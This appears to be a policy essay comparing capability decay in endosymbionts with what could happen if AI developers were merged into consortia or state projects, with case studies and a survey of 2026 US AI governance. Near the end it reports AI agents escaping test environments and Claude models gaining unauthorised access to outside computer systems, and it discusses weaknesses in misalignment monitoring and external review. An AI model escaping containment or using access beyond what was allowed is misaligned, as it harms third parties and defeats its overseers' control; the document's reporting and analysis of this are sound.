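Here λ is the rate at which the government matches the members' contributions, and θ is the value to one member of a dollar of Sematech research, relative to a dollar of its own research. Suppose 14 equally large members each contribute 1 percent of their sales and the government matches this (λ = 1). Sematech's budget then equals 28 percent of one member's sales. Each member can cut its own research by 28θ percent of sales without losing any effective research. If it does, its total research spending, including the 1 percent contribution, falls by (28θ − 1) percent of sales.

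For a fall of 1.4 percent, θ is about 0.086, so each dollar spent at Sematech replaced about 9 cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14. A slight efficiency advantage over its members would therefore be enough to explain the whole reduction.

In the model, however, Sematech's research can fully replace a firm's own, which leaves out tacit knowledge. Suppose a firm closes the team that tests its etching machines because Sematech is testing the same machines. The firm gets the results for less money. If Sematech later shut down, the firm could resume testing quickly if it had moved those engineers to other work, but it would have to rebuild the team if they had left. Its research spending would have fallen by the same amount in either case. To tell whether a firm had cut wasteful duplication or lost an ability, one would need to know what happened to the engineers, or how firms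 managed after leaving the consortium. Irwin and Klenow had no such data, and their productivity estimates were too imprecise to help.

Some evidence suggests that the savings were real. Intel paid Sematech about $17 million a year and believed that better production had saved it $200 to $300 million. Irwin and Klenow also asked the members, but only five replied. Three said Sematech had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less by making research more efficient. Members still did most of their research themselves, so any dependence on Sematech was probably limited.

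The size of the reduction is less certain. The National Academies' *SEMATECH Revisited* calls the reduction small and only marginally significant. That seems a little harsh, since Irwin and Klenow's main estimates are 2.6 to 3.8 times their standard errors. But the result depends on six firms that chose to join, and it shows only how members changed relative to other firms.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, an American submarine-launched nuclear warhead. The weapons complex made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the production plant, keeping only a small pilot plant. When the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US warheads, began to refurbish the W76 in 2000, it needed to make Fogbank again but no longer knew how. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, explains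 that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

NNSA recognised the problem and made a sensible plan to open a new plant early enough to spend two years relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant opened about a year late, and NNSA moved the pilot plant's funding to other programmes after 2003. When work at the pilot plant resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but they did less of this work than planned.

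NNSA had put off developing the substitute partly because the Navy preferred a material already proven in nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA was confident it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches, and an emergency effort did not solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million: $22 million for fixing production, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million for keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, NNSA later announced that it had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008.

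MacKenzie and Spinardi had argued in 1995 that tacit knowledge of this kind could disappear. The fuller version, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers among them insisted that computer models did not remove the need for human judgement, which they had developed partly through nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if countries stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for about two generations, they would have to partly reinvent the weapons, even if every document survived.

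MacKenzie and Spinardi's historical evidence includes the Soviet atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. The Soviet attempt to copy it took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to create the original. The difficulty of producing plutonium in a country damaged by war explains some of that time, but MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that Soviet engineers also had to develop the practical skills for themselves.

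Fogbank partly supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. The skills disappeared in much less than two generations, but many of the records and nearly all the equipment were gone too, so the loss of tacit knowledge was only part of the problem. The auditors mainly blame poor management, and note that the one-year delay in opening the new plant almost exactly matches the delay to the warheads. The loss was also reversible, unlike the loss of a gene in *Buchnera*. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people relearning a task have an advantage because they know it is possible and can bring related skills from other fields.

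The weapons complex lost the skill of making Fogbank through disuse, without being absorbed by another organisation. A merger or consortium could cause the same kind of loss if it moved a task elsewhere and the original team stopped practising it.

### The Manhattan Project

The wartime effort to build an atomic bomb shows how well pooling talent can work. The first plan for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff. According to *Knowing Machines*, the physicists had badly underestimated the engineering. For example, they expected the military to supply a suitable gun for firing one piece of nuclear material into another, but they had to design most of it themselves.

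Los Alamos also explored more than one design. In the spring of 1944 its scientists found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many neutrons for the gun design to work reliably, and they abandoned the plutonium gun in July. They could still use a gun for uranium, and they already had the idea of implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Implosion required expertise in how materials flow under pressure, where the Los Alamos physicists were weak. Geoffrey Taylor, a member of the British delegation, supplied much of the insight they needed. Los Alamos successfully tested an implosion bomb in July 1945.

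The project is strong evidence that integration can create abilities quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether the participants could work alone afterwards. Britain's attempt to copy the American bomb is a partial test, because several British scientists had worked on the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the British attempt took longer than the original project and led to a significantly different design. Britain had never built a bomb before, so this does not show that it had lost an ability. But helping with a joint project had evidently not given it everything it needed to repeat the work alone.

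### Practice, alternatives and time

These cases differ in whether people kept doing the work. Los Alamos kept giving its staff new problems, and Sematech's members still had to design and make chips. The members' outside customers would buy from a competitor if their products fell behind, so the members had a reason to continue most of their research. Only the weapons programme used Fogbank, and production stopped when the programme needed no more.

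It also matters whether another approach or employer is available. Los Alamos could turn to implosion when the plutonium gun failed, but NNSA did not start developing its substitute for Fogbank until 2007. For employees, *Monopolizing Minds* (He and Xue, 2025) gives direct evidence from about 3,300 mergers between innovative US firms. It focuses on inventors who already had few possible employers in their field and area, and whose choice was expected to shrink further with the merger. At the acquired firms, these inventors produced 0.13 fewer patents a year than less affected inventors, a difference equal to 20 percent of the average. At the buyers, the difference was 15 percent.

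He and Xue's explanation is that inventors put less effort into new ideas and skills when they can't use an outside offer to bargain for a share of the rewards. The affected inventors also earned less and became less likely to change employers. Failed mergers had no similar effect. But the same merger can also do good, because inventors' output tended to rise when the merging firms had complementary research, especially at the acquired firm.

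The effects of integration may also take years to appear. In He and Xue's data, the gap between more and less affected inventors widened over time. Most of the merger studies cover only a few years, while many of the original staff are still working. They can detect disruption and weaker incentives, but not the slower loss of ability when experienced people retire without having trained successors. The Manhattan Project was too short to reveal such a loss, and Irwin and Klenow observed only the first six years of Sematech.

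Firms that become independent again would be a better test of whether absorbed units keep their abilities. He and Xue looked at spin-offs, in which a company separates part of its business, and found that the inventors most affected by a lack of other employers tended to become more productive afterwards. There were too few spin-offs for the result to be statistically significant, and companies may choose to spin off the units most able to survive alone.

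## How closely are AI developers being bound together and to states?

As of December 2026, the leading US AI developers are still separate, competing companies. They have made joint safety pledges to governments, contributed computing power to a federal science programme and started planning a common standards body. Several rely on a handful of cloud companies for their computers, and some start-ups have lost many of their researchers to larger firms.

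The table lists the arrangements roughly from loosest to tightest.

| Arrangement | Who supplies money and computing power? | Who sets the rules? | Can a developer leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dumfries House Principles (UK pledge) | Each company, for itself | A British foundation drafted them | Yes |
| White House Accord (US pledge) | Each company, for itself | The signatories, with deadlines agreed with a White House task force | Yes, without penalty |
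| Planned standards body | Probably the industry | The body, which three developers are setting up | Probably, unless a law makes membership compulsory |
| Genesis Mission Consortium | Companies give tools and computing credits; federal agencies fund research | The Energy Department sets the goals | Probably, since developers keep their own businesses |
| SAFE AI Act (draft law) | Each developer, for its own models | The US Commerce Department | Not while it develops frontier models in the US |
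| Cloud contracts | The cloud company, for payment and sometimes shares | The contract | Yes, but moving is slow and expensive |
| Deals that absorb a start-up's staff | The larger company | The larger company | The staff can, but the start-up may not get them back |

### Pledges to governments

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of checks on frontier models, the most capable models. Each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside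 auditor should check it again. A committee of independent board members should then receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

Nearly all of this happens inside each company. The main thing the signatories will do together is meet regularly to agree on standards and good practice.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon came to the meeting but declined to sign. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves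 other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

A few days later Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. It has no budget or legal authority, as Stan reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), but its leaders have power through their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. The other three are the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's research chief and the head of the government's personnel office.

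On 3 December the Force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of a "nonbinding accord", as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls it, quoting the news site Semafor. The companies are to hire their outside auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

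A company could miss these deadlines without breaking any law, but it might hesitate to annoy officials who can investigate it or buy its products. The government already appears to have more influence than the Accord's wording suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses a bill that would require official approval before a company releases an advanced model, and says this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

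The United Kingdom has a looser arrangement. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the ten Dumfries House Principles in early December. King Charles had invited the participants to a meeting in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on UK-US relations, drafted the text. The principles commit companies to a "human-centred approach" to AI. Microsoft signed them but not the Accord, so developers and their suppliers can evidently still choose which pledges to join.

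### A standards body run by the companies

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a permanent organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organisation to test the most powerful models before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need first-rate technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

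The model is FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. FINRA can fine firms or expel them. A firm that deals with the public generally has to be a member, so it can't simply leave and carry on trading.

The planned AI body would not have this legal backing. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that nobody has set out how it would enforce these standards. The three companies had wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

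The body could influence companies that never join it, even without legal powers. The Accord's signatories have promised to hire outside auditors, and if the new body certifies most of the good auditors, its standards will in practice apply to Meta and xAI as well. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that early design choices would decide whether such a regulator worked. Certification looks like one of the more important of those choices.

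Other companies are suspicious. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Aiden Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

### Computing power for government science

The Genesis Mission is a US Energy Department programme to use AI in science, partly by building a national AI platform. More than a dozen federal agencies now take part. In February 2026 the programme gained a consortium through which companies and government scientists share expertise.

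In October, 11 partners pledged the consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, which pay for time on a company's computers (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, 2026). Nvidia promised $1 billion, its rival AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight partners, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million or so. These sums may overstate what the companies are giving up, because a credit usually costs less to provide than its listed price.

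The consortium is the only arrangement here in which several leading developers contribute substantial resources to a common project. But it isn't a national project, because the developers supply the state rather than being supplied by it. Government scientists are more likely to come to rely on the developers' tools than the developers are to rely on the consortium.

Some public money does reach companies through the wider programme. Large research teams needed a private partner to apply for a $293 million funding round, and companies took part in more of the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits did. The money is split among so many teams that each grant is tiny compared with the leading developers' budgets.

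### Government evaluators inside the companies

The draft Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would bind developers to the state much more closely. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published its outline on 19 November 2026. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

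The draft would also let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, limit the resources used to develop them, or require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

Developers would remain private companies with their own money, staff and computers, so this would be regulation, not a merger. But a developer could no longer opt out of the rules without giving up frontier models or perhaps moving abroad. The outline includes civil penalties for violations, and developers would be liable if unintended behavior by their models harmed others.

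The bill is far from becoming law, and only one Republican has backed it. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. However, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to stop a dangerous model.

Two rival bills would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but would leave testing to independent organisations. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

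### Dependence on cloud companies

The tightest existing ties are commercial. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of theirs from cloud companies. Google has its own data centres and designs its own chips.

Cloud companies have also invested in the developers that rent from them. In January 2025, FTC staff published a report on the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. They found that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. They also warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers.

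Switching chip suppliers is difficult partly because Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips work differently, and engineers have to adapt a developer's software to each kind. A developer that has tuned all its software to one supplier's chips would lose time if that supplier raised its prices or cut it off.

But developers are reducing their dependence on any single cloud company, though they still depend heavily on cloud companies as a group. Microsoft was at first OpenAI's only cloud supplier. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon the following month. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia.

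### Buying the people instead of the company

In some deals, a larger company nearly absorbs an AI start-up without formally buying it. The larger company hires the founders and much of the research team, and pays the start-up for a licence to its technology. The rest of the start-up continues as a separate company.

Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in March 2024. It hired two of the founders and most of the staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million. The UK's competition authority later decided the deal counted as a merger but allowed it. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August, reportedly for $2.7 billion. Character.AI had trained its own language models, but the *Financial Times* reported in October 2024 that it had stopped and would concentrate on its consumer chatbots.

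Character.AI is a clear example of an AI developer that gave up an important ability, training models, after losing key researchers. It doesn't show that the ability decayed, because training had also become very expensive and a small company might have stopped anyway. The researchers took their skills to Google, so the wider industry may have lost little.

SpaceX bought xAI outright in February 2026, so The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX among the companies that met the task force in December. The deal put a leading developer inside a larger company but did not combine it with another leading developer.

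### Nationalisation and a single project

Some proposals would go much further. One, from August 2026, is that the US government should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if markets reject them.

The condition matters because both companies need huge amounts of outside money. In September 2026, Basu reports, Anthropic was preparing a public share sale and thought it could be valued at more than $2 trillion. OpenAI had delayed its own share sale but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, valuing it at roughly $1.4 trillion. Buying both companies at those prices would cost about half of what the US federal government spends in a year. If investors lost faith, the companies' prices would collapse and they would need another source of money, making nationalisation cheaper and more tempting.

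A government could own the two companies without merging them. Each could keep its own staff and methods, much as the US government funds several nuclear weapons laboratories. Google, Meta and SpaceX would still be private competitors. But the state would supply the money and set the rules for both companies, and neither could leave without the government's consent.

A single Western project would combine the developers themselves. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would end up running such a project because start-ups could not keep superintelligent AI secure. Later that year, the research group Forethought published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). Forethought concluded that a single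 project could increase or reduce racing and could improve or weaken security, but would concentrate power. On balance, it leaned against one.

Supporters of a single AI project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which pooled scientific talent very effectively. Critics attacked that comparison in September 2026, and it has clear weaknesses. The Manhattan Project had one customer and a definite goal, and a test explosion could show whether it had succeeded. Nobody had to pull its laboratories out of a competitive market. AI developers already sell many products to the public, and no single test would show that their work was finished or safe.

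### What could integration improve?

The main hope is that developers would race less. A developer that slows down for more safety testing may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't. If all of them have to slow down, none is at a disadvantage. Amodei called for a slower pace of development in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported this.

Common rules could achieve much of this without a merger. The SAFE AI Act, for example, could limit the growth of capabilities at every US developer at once. But neither US rules nor a US merger would bind developers elsewhere. A single Western project could slow the race among Western developers, but Forethought pointed out that it might also make China race harder.

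The case for better security is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose five developers have similar models, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of losing its model to thieves. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

A single project would therefore be safer if its own risk was below 41 percent. This seems to favour a merger, but the single project would hold all the companies' secrets, so foreign intelligence services would concentrate on it and a successful theft would do more damage. A government can also help several companies guard their models without merging them.

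Developers could also pool their safety work. Hassabis's proposal depends on this, because no small auditor could afford the staff and computers to test frontier models thoroughly. A shared body could also learn from accidents at every company, while a single company might see only its own.

Finally, integration with the state could give the public more control. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that the government should set binding safety standards because companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust. They welcomed voluntary transparency but pointed out that it goes only as far as companies allow. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, made the same point in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026): "No industry gets to police itself,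 and AI shouldn't be the exception." Trump, by contrast, says that AI firms should police themselves.

The letter and the bill call for public rules, a weaker demand than public ownership. If the government owned the main developer, it would have to regulate itself, and officials might be reluctant to report problems in a project they were responsible for.

### What could it make worse?

The most direct objection to a merger is that it would concentrate power. When there are several developers, a company that tries to misuse its models faces rivals with similar models, and dissatisfied employees can leave for another employer. A single project would remove both checks. The president, minister or chief executive who controlled it might have far more capable AI than anyone else in the country.

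Supporters could reply that a government project would answer to courts, legislators and voters, while a private company answers mainly to its owners. That is a fair point where those institutions work well, but a secret project would be hard for any of them to oversee, and security is one of the main reasons for having a single project.

Integration could also make methods too uniform. Suppose three evaluators each miss 20 percent of dangerous behaviours. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 percent of those behaviours (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same test, they may all miss the same 20 percent. Real evaluators already share many ideas, so having three would help less than the independent case suggests. A standards body could preserve some variety in methods by specifying what a test has to establish and letting auditors choose how.

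Competition might suffer well before any merger. Large companies can afford audits and board committees more easily than small ones, so rules written by the three leading developers could keep new rivals out, even if nobody intended that. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails and objects mainly to who writes them. A government regulator would address part of this objection. So would giving smaller developers a real say in the standards body, but the three companies have not announced how they would do this.

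A merger would also leave AI researchers with fewer possible employers. Results from He and Xue suggest that this could make some of them less productive, although working with colleagues whose skills complement theirs could have the opposite effect.

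## Which parts of the biology apply to AI developers?

A developer that joined a consortium or national project would probably lose some of the abilities it stopped using, much as *Buchnera* lost genes for nutrients that the aphid supplies. Most other causes of decay in endosymbionts apply less well to companies. Muller's ratchet hardly applies, because it occurs only in populations that reproduce.

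This comparison is an inference. Several researchers have written about AI and major evolutionary transitions, but the works discussed below concern either AI agents or people and AI systems, not merged developers.

### Evolutionary transitions and AI

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the parts of a larger unit become simpler because simple parts are easier to control, even though intelligent ones may be more useful. A part that can innovate can also work against the whole, as cancer cells do in an animal, and preventing this takes substantial resources. They think this need for control may eventually limit how much the larger unit can learn.

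If that holds for organisations, a government running a national project might prefer developers that can do little by themselves. It could then weaken them on purpose, with no need for gradual decay.

Human culture is an exception to this pattern. People use language to pass on what they learn, and they move freely between overlapping groups, so a society can have specialists and still keep a wide range of abilities. A merged AI project might avoid the simplification seen in insect colonies if its staff could still join and leave freely.

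Rainey and Hochberg's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) considers a much broader merger, between humanity and AI. It argues that the two could become so dependent on each other that natural selection would act on them as a unit. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary from Rainey's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, gives the example of people who rely on AI for memory and decisions and find it harder and harder to manage without it. Rainey and Hochberg imagine a future in which people provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information, though they accept that this is speculative.

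*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets stricter conditions for a new evolutionary individual. Combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce, and pass on their features. An AI system that its developer keeps retraining does not meet these conditions, because it changes without leaving descendants. But a society could create the right conditions by giving each child an AI system copied from its parents' systems, an example Rainey used in 2023.

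Rainey also discusses businesses, which vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. That could change if a company stored its routines, knowledge and training methods in a portable AI system. Someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit staff there, and the new company would resemble its parent. Competition might then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and those companies might keep only staff who followed the AI's routines. Rainey warns that people could become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria are in cells.

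Today's AI developers do not reproduce in this way, but they could still become unable to separate. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* makes this distinction for human societies, whose members have come to depend on each other much more although the societies do not reproduce in the Darwinian sense. So a merged project could become a dependency trap without being a new evolutionary individual.

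### Comparing the causes

The table matches each cause of decay in endosymbionts with the closest equivalent for an AI developer.

| Cause in endosymbionts | Equivalent for a developer | What one would observe | How well it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host supplies what a gene used to provide | A shared body takes over a task | The developer closes its own team and can no longer do the task alone | Well |
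| Small numbers | Only a few people have a skill | Useful skills disappear when those people leave | Partly |
| No exchange with outsiders | Secrecy and limits on changing jobs | The developer hires few outsiders and keeps repeating old mistakes | Partly |
| Loss of repair | Weaker testing and review | Faults last longer before anyone finds them | Fairly well |
| Inheritance through one host | Money, chips and permission come from one body | The developer has no other customers or suppliers | Partly |
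| Selection among hosts | Consortia or national projects compete | Bad projects close and better ones replace them | Poorly |
| Muller's ratchet | No close equivalent | Faults build up that nobody can reverse | Very poorly |

**Functions supplied by the host.** Selection preserves a gene only while losing it would do harm, and a company usually pays for a team only while it needs the team's work. Suppose a consortium starts testing every member's models for dangerous abilities. A member might keep its own testers at first, then stop replacing those who leave. Eventually it might be unable to tell whether the consortium's results were right. The US weapons complex similarly lost the ability to make Fogbank after production stopped.

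One loss could also lead to others, as in the domino theory of gene loss. A developer that stopped training its own models would have less use for the people who prepare training data or keep thousands of chips working together.

Managers can close a team much faster than a bacterium loses a gene, but they can also hire a new team. As with Sematech's members, how quickly a developer could resume the work after leaving would show whether it had made a saving or lost an ability.

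**Small numbers.** A developer can lose a valuable skill by chance if few people have it. Suppose each expert has a 15 percent chance of leaving in any year, and nobody trains replacements. The chance that every expert has gone after five years is about 56 percent if the developer started with one, 17 percent if it started with three, and 0.3 percent if it started with ten. The risk is higher if colleagues tend to leave together, as they did when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff.

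A merger could help by pooling the experts of five companies into one larger group, but it could also leave the industry with fewer experts in total if the merged project keeps only one team.

None of this is Muller's ratchet, because engineers who find a fault in their software can fix it or go back to an earlier version. Even if companies began to reproduce as Rainey describes, they could still restore an earlier version.

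AI models themselves are a closer parallel. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues cite early results in which models trained on their own outputs lost more of the rare cases in their data with each round. Fresh data from elsewhere could replace what was missing, much as recombination can restore a damaged gene. But unlike an endosymbiont, which has no stored copy of the genes it has lost, developers can also keep the original data.

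**No exchange with outsiders.** *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) reports that when AT&T dominated the US telephone industry, its research arm, Bell Labs, made inventions that led to semiconductors and solar cells. But AT&T held back others, including the answering machine, because it feared they would hurt its business. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made the company license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Follow-on innovation outside telecommunications then rose by 15 percent.

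This is good evidence that other companies lose out when one organisation keeps its knowledge to itself, but weaker evidence that isolation harms that organisation. Bell Labs remained very inventive, partly because AT&T's monopoly profits paid for research with no immediate use.

Competing AI developers also keep secrets from each other, so a merger could increase the exchange of ideas among its members. A secret national project would increase exchange among its members but reduce it with everyone else. Its staff could still read published research and it could still hire new people, so it would be much less isolated than *Buchnera*.

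**Loss of repair.** Testing and review do roughly for a developer what repair enzymes do for a genome. If they get worse, other problems last longer and may cause further damage. Unlike a repair enzyme, which acts directly on the damage it finds, a reviewer who finds a fault has to persuade someone to fix it. Outsiders can also review a developer's work, much as nuclear genes supply mitochondria with repair enzymes, so a consortium with excellent reviewers could leave its members better protected than before.

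*Buchnera* is inherited only through its aphid host, so its survival depends on the aphid's. Similarly, a developer that got all its money, chips and legal permission from one consortium would depend on the consortium's success. This is an argument for close integration, because such a developer would gain less from undermining the common rules.

A developer in the consortium would also be in trouble if the consortium failed, but it could look for another investor or cloud supplier, and its staff could find other jobs. *Buchnera* has no such options outside the aphid.

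**Selection among hosts.** Selection among aphids helps keep *Buchnera* useful, but it works best with many hosts. There might be only two or three national AI projects, and politics or luck could decide which survived. A government could also keep a failing project going for decades. The failure of one powerful project could harm people everywhere.

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that outside structures can impose selection on groups that would not otherwise be subject to it. A government could do something similar by funding several AI projects, closing the worst and copying the methods of the best. But it would need separate projects to choose from. A single merged project could lose abilities through disuse, and it would lack the competition that limits this damage in *Buchnera*.

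### When extra reviewers add little

Since review is the nearest thing a developer has to DNA repair, it matters whether a merged project could keep its reviewers independent. In practice, reviewers' mistakes are likely to overlap only partly. Suppose three review teams each miss a serious flaw with probability 0.3. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Suppose instead that a shared blind spot accounts for 0.2 of each team's 0.3. With probability 0.2, then, all three teams miss the flaw. Otherwise, each team misses it independently with probability *q*, where

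0.2 + 0.8*q* = 0.3

This gives *q* = 0.125, so the chance that all three miss the flaw is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.20

| Reviewers | Chance that all miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| One team | 0.30 |
| Two teams with the shared blind spot | 0.21 |
| Three teams with the shared blind spot | 0.20 |
| Two teams with the shared blind spot, plus a weaker team with independent mistakes | 0.11 |
| Three teams with independent mistakes | 0.027 |

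The weaker team in the table misses half of all flaws, yet it helps far more than a third team that uses the usual methods. A merged project could therefore keep three review teams and get little more protection than from one if they all use the same methods.

Anthropic's dealings with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, show what outside reviewers can add. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act in ways their developers did not intend. The report included a review of this assessment by Anthropic's model Claude, which might share some of the company's blind spots because Anthropic trained it.

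In October, METR published its own review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

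Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication. However, the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check it against the company's other records.

METR had much more access when it examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did redact material this time, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, the company said, it could help other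 developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers could not judge the evidence for themselves.

More access can also make reviewers less independent. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and gave them company hardware and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analyses. Such access should help them find faults, but people who work alongside a company's staff every day may come to share its assumptions.

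A reviewer that works for the whole industry could also miss the same dangers at every company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Examining all four lets METR compare them, but if METR overlooks a type of danger at one company, it may overlook the same type at the others.

Sometimes preparing for outside review exposes a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, its staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found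 no others as serious.

All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected. A consortium that used one partner for all its members' tests could expose every member to the same mistake.

### Can people prevent the decay?

The best objection to the comparison is probably that people, unlike bacteria, can foresee a loss of ability and act to prevent it. But the managers responsible for Fogbank foresaw the problem, made a sensible plan and then failed to carry it out.

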